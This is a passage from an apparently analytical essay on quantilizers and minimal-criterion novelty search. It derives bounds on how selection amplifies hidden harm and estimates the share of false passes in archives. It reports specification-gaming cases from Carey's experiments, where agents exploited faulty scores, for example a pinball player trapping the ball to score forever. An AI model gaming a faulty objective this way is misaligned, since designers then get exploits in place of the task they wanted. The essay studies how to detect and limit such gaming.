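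E[h | pass] = (1/q) · Σ D(x)h(x) over passing x ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(x)h(x) over all x = E[h]/q

The inequality holds because adding the failing candidates back can't reduce the sum. If 10% of candidates pass, the average harm among them is at most ten times the average for the base distribution. The average among them reaches that limit only if every harmful candidate passes.

The proof holds regardless of how good the test is. Suppose the designer measures harm as 1 for a false pass and 0 for anything else, one draw in a million is a false pass, and q is 10%. Then at most one in 100,000 passing candidates is a false pass.

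The same bound is the main attraction of quantilizers, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed for AI systems whose goals may be misspecified. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q. Its expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution when q is 10%, and at most a hundred times when q is 1%.

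A quantilizer's designer chooses q, while the designer of a minimal criterion chooses the threshold and has to accept whatever q results. In the strategy-game experiments of Liapis and colleagues, the same playability test passed about 3% of random small maps but only 10 in a million large ones, so the bound is about 33 for small maps and 100,000 for large ones.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simulated games, using scores that left out part of what the designer wanted. Agents trained to maximise these scores exploited them. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely.

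The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. They did better than the maximising agents by the true measure in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping game, and only with q at 1%. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments therefore support limited selection more as protection against a faulty score than as a way to improve on imitation.

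### When the bound promises little

A bound on how much harm increases helps little if the base distribution is already harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an artificial example with five possible outputs, whose average true reward was 0.31 before any selection. One faulty score greatly overrated an output easy to reach from the base distribution. A method restricted to a limited distance from that distribution still ended with a true reward of about 0.04, while the faulty score rose to 0.87.

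The bound also leaves out lost benefits. Suppose half the candidates have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the average is zero. If only the harmful half passes, the benefits that balanced the harm are lost and the average becomes a harm of 100. The bound still holds, because the average before the test, counting only harms, was 50 and q is one half. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

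An evolutionary search weakens the bound further by applying its test in every generation. If half the candidates pass each time, only one in 1,024 lineages would pass all ten tests in ten generations by random mutation alone, so the bound is then 1,024 times the harm that ten rounds of mutation without selection would produce. MIRI similarly notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

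Still, 1,024 is an upper limit, and it no longer holds once the search selects for novelty. Without that selection, the real increase may be far smaller, and there is none if the test is unrelated to harm.

### Why novelty breaks the bound

The proof of the bound assumes that the program chooses among passing candidates in proportion to how often the base distribution produces them. Selection for novelty departs from those proportions by design.

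Suppose the candidates that pass fall into 1,000 cells, and one cell, with a base probability of one in a million, contains only false passes. If 10% of all candidates pass and the program draws from them at random, one in 100,000 of its draws comes from that cell. If the program spreads its candidates evenly over the 1,000 cells, one in 1,000 does. That is 1,000 times the cell's base probability, although the bound for q = 10% allows only a tenfold increase.

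In general, spreading candidates evenly over m passing cells multiplies a cell's base probability p by

1/(m × p)

With 1,000 cells and a base probability of one in a billion, the increase is a millionfold. The increase has no upper limit, because it grows as false passes become rarer.

These figures are illustrative, not experimental results. They assume a perfectly even spread, which novelty search only approaches in the long run. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* notes that candidates are never spread exactly evenly, and that selection keeps moving them towards whichever areas are emptier at the time. The spread also excludes any cells that candidates can't reach. But even if a search gives the false cell only a tenth of an even share, the increase is still a hundredfold.

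MAP-Elites comes closer to the calculation, because a finished map represents every filled cell equally, no matter how rarely random candidates land there.

A related objection to satisficing in general, from MIRI, is that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because maximising can be an extremely effective way to reach a threshold. A threshold determines which choices are acceptable but not how an agent or program picks among them. Quantilizers also limit how the choice is made, so they have a guarantee that a minimal criterion alone does not.

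Carey gives a theorem of Taylor's that makes it unlikely that a better novelty rule could keep the guarantee. Under any selection rule, consider the candidate whose probability rises by the largest factor over its base probability. If all the harm lies in that candidate, the expected harm rises by the same factor. Any rule that makes a rare candidate much more likely to be chosen therefore risks a large increase in expected harm.

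A designer could cap the increase, for example by never giving a cell more than 100 times its base probability. The false cell in the example would then supply at most one in 10,000 candidates instead of one in a thousand. But the cap would equally limit a rare cell that held a brilliant solution. It would also be hard to enforce, because the program would need millions of random candidates to estimate a probability of one in a million. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes even the original quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

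This trade-off seems unavoidable, because people use novelty search to find things that a random generator would almost never produce. Whether an even spread is worth the risk depends on how many of the rare cells contain real competence rather than false passes.

### How much of an archive could be false?

Suppose a map has 10,000 cells. Competent solutions are possible in 500 of them (5%), and all of these solutions pass the test. No competent solution is possible in the other 9,500 cells, but 95 of them (1%) can hold a candidate that passes anyway. If the search fills every cell it can, the archive has 595 entries, and 95 of them (16%) are false passes. If 10% of the other cells can hold false passes instead of 1%, the archive has 1,450 entries, and 950 of them (about 66%) are false passes.

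Let c be the share of cells that can hold competent solutions, and f the share of the remaining cells that can hold false passes. Then

false share of a full archive = f(1 − c) / [c + f(1 − c)]

| Cells where competence is possible (c) | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | 16% | 66% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

When few cells can hold anything competent, a competence test that rarely makes a mistake can still fill much of the archive with false positives, just as most positive results for a rare disease can be wrong even if the test is accurate. If only 1% of cells can hold anything competent and the test rejects everything in 99% of the others, about half the archive is false positives.

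This calculation is also an illustration. It assumes that the search fills every cell where something can pass and that every cell where competence is possible ends up with a competent candidate. The second assumption is generous because, in MAP-Elites, an exploit can replace a competent candidate in the same cell, which would raise the false share. The first could make the calculated false share too high or too low, because a search that stops early may have missed more of the false cells or more of the competent ones.

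Once the search has found all 500 competent solutions, every further cell it fills contains a false pass. The archive keeps growing and every new entry meets the criterion, so the designer may think the search is still making progress.

Raising the threshold reduces the share of false passes in the archive only if it removes a larger proportion of the false passes than of the competent solutions. Suppose it removes half of the 95 false passes and half of the 500 competent solutions. False passes still make up 16% of the archive, and the designer has lost 250 good solutions.

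No published experiment seems to have measured f. Measuring it would be hard because it requires a perfect test of competence for every cell. The nearest evidence comes from Cully and Mouret's walking robot, where many gaits in the hardest-to-reach regions exploited errors in the simulator. This fits the argument that rare cells are especially likely to hold false passes, but their search used local competition rather than a fixed pass mark.

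### Is survival a crude test?

Lehman and Stanley concede that a minimal criterion must be "carefully considered just like the fitness function". *Agent Spaces* says much the same about the measure of behaviour, which the designer must also fit to the domain. Switching from a quality score to minimal-criteria novelty search therefore replaces one specification with two, one for competence and one for difference. Each may be easier to write than the original score, but both still take work to design.

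The natural reply is that survival is also a crude test, yet evolution produced orchids, octopuses and bats with it. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) take a similar view in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They describe the minimal criterion in open-ended algorithms as a binary survival threshold, and quote Simon's remark that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'" and do not in general optimise.

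But survival is crude only in that its result is a single yes or no. Hamidi and Deacon describe a simple bacterium that has to find food, control its water balance and keep its temperature and acidity within limits. Each of these has a lethal limit, so each works as a minimal criterion, and an organism that meets only three of the four dies. If a random variant had a 10% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, only one in 10,000 would pass all four. Checking only whether a robot ended up inside a maze is a much weaker test than survival.

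Organisms also have to stay within these limits all their lives, and so do their offspring, while predators, parasites and competitors keep changing what survival requires. By contrast, a robot that passes a ten-second trial in a simulator may never be tested again.

A more basic difference is that nature has no designer whose wishes the results could fail to meet. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested. It reproduces, so it passes the test of natural selection. But if someone had set up evolution to produce animals that can feed themselves, the tapeworm would be a false pass. The variety of life shows that a yes-or-no test can lead to many workable designs, but not that those designs would satisfy someone who wanted something more specific than survival.

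The threshold also probably does not explain all of the variety. Hamidi and Deacon argue that adaptation needs both the optimisation of fitness and the open-ended production of diversity. They add that evolutionary theory includes random drift and periods of relaxed selection, which seem necessary to explain why life became more complex. The argument from nature therefore gives fairly good support to researchers in artificial life, who may welcome anything that persists, but weak support to an engineer who needs a robot to do a particular job.

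### Testing for several things at once

If survival works well because it combines many tests, a designer could combine tests too. Suppose each of three tests lets a false pass into 10% of the cells where competence is impossible, and their errors are independent. In the map of 10,000 cells, requiring a cell to pass all three tests instead of one would reduce the false share from 66% to 2%.

This depends heavily on the tests having different faults. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of the incompetent cells can pass every test because of one shared fault, such as an error in a physics engine that all the tests use. Each test on its own is still wrong in 10% of the incompetent cells.

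| Number of tests a candidate must pass | False share, unrelated faults | False share, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 16% | 26% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

With the shared fault, adding more tests can't bring the false share below 16%. A fourth test in the same simulator therefore helps much less than one in a different simulator or on a real robot.

More tests also reject more competent candidates. If three independent tests each wrongly fail 5% of competent candidates, about 14% of those candidates fail at least one test.

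The designer should avoid averaging the tests, because a high result on one could then make up for failure on another. A limit on a single measurement can have the same problem if it applies to an average. Hamidi and Deacon discuss an animal that has to gather food while keeping its average risk within a budget. Suppose the limit is a 5% risk of death per day, and foraging in the open carries a risk of 10%. An animal that forages in the open every day fails, but one that alternates between days of foraging and days of hiding passes, even though it is in just as much danger on the days it goes out. If the designer objects to any day with a 10% risk, the criterion has to apply to each day separately.

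### Checking the most unusual passes

An audit checks part of the archive with a more accurate but more demanding test, such as running a trial on a physical robot or having a person watch a video. Detecting that something is wrong usually takes few checks. If 95 of 595 entries are false, 20 random checks have about a 97% chance of finding at least one, but finding all 95 is much harder.

False passes that were common in the base distribution would probably turn up in early tests, before anyone ran a long search. Those that remain are more likely to be in cells that random candidates almost never reach. A designer can identify these cells by generating, say, 100,000 random candidates and noting which cells the search filled but none of them hit.

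Suppose 80 of the 95 false passes are among the 150 entries in the rarest cells. Auditing those 150 would leave 15 false entries out of 515, or 3%. Auditing 150 entries at random would remove only about 24 false passes and leave the false share at about 12%. Targeting rare cells has this advantage only if false passes are more common there, so the designer should also check some entries from other cells.

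A strange result is a reason to check a candidate, but not to reject it. The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows looked as odd as an exploit, but it really could walk. People may be good at this kind of judgement. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* is a precedent for combining novelty search with human choices, although picking promising candidates is a different job from looking for false passes.

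Audits work best during the search, before the descendants of a false pass have spread to other cells.

### Revising the criterion

Revising the criterion can remove everything that relies on the same fault, rather than only individual candidates, as an audit does. Carey notes that designers sometimes value exploits because they can use them to patch errors in the reward or the physics. Chromaria's ban on planting in the first 25 ticks was such a patch.

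Suppose the 95 false passes come from three separate faults, which account for 60, 25 and 10 of them. Fixing the largest fault lowers the false share from 16% to 6.5%, and fixing the next lowers it to 2%. Twenty random checks would have a 97% chance of finding a false pass at the start, but only about 33% once the two larger faults are fixed. A clean audit after several revisions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

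Revision also depends on the designer recognizing what the exploit has in common with others. A rule against robots that bounce at one frequency would remove the robot that the audit found, but a robot with a slightly different bounce would pass. A rule against every gait in which all the feet leave the ground would stop the exploit but also exclude real running. For the simulator with the two-metre error, correcting its distance measurement would be better than either rule.

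Revision takes less work to apply than the other remedies, but someone must first find the fault. Additional tests can stop exploits that nobody has thought of, as long as the new tests don't share the fault that allows those exploits. Audits take the most work per candidate, but only they can reveal a fault in the whole set of tests. It therefore makes sense to start with a few different tests, audit the rare passes during the run, and use the findings to revise the tests.

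After each revision, the program has to retest its stored candidates, and it should remove the descriptors of those that now fail from the novelty archive. Otherwise, a competent candidate that later behaves similarly to the failed ones will get a low novelty score.
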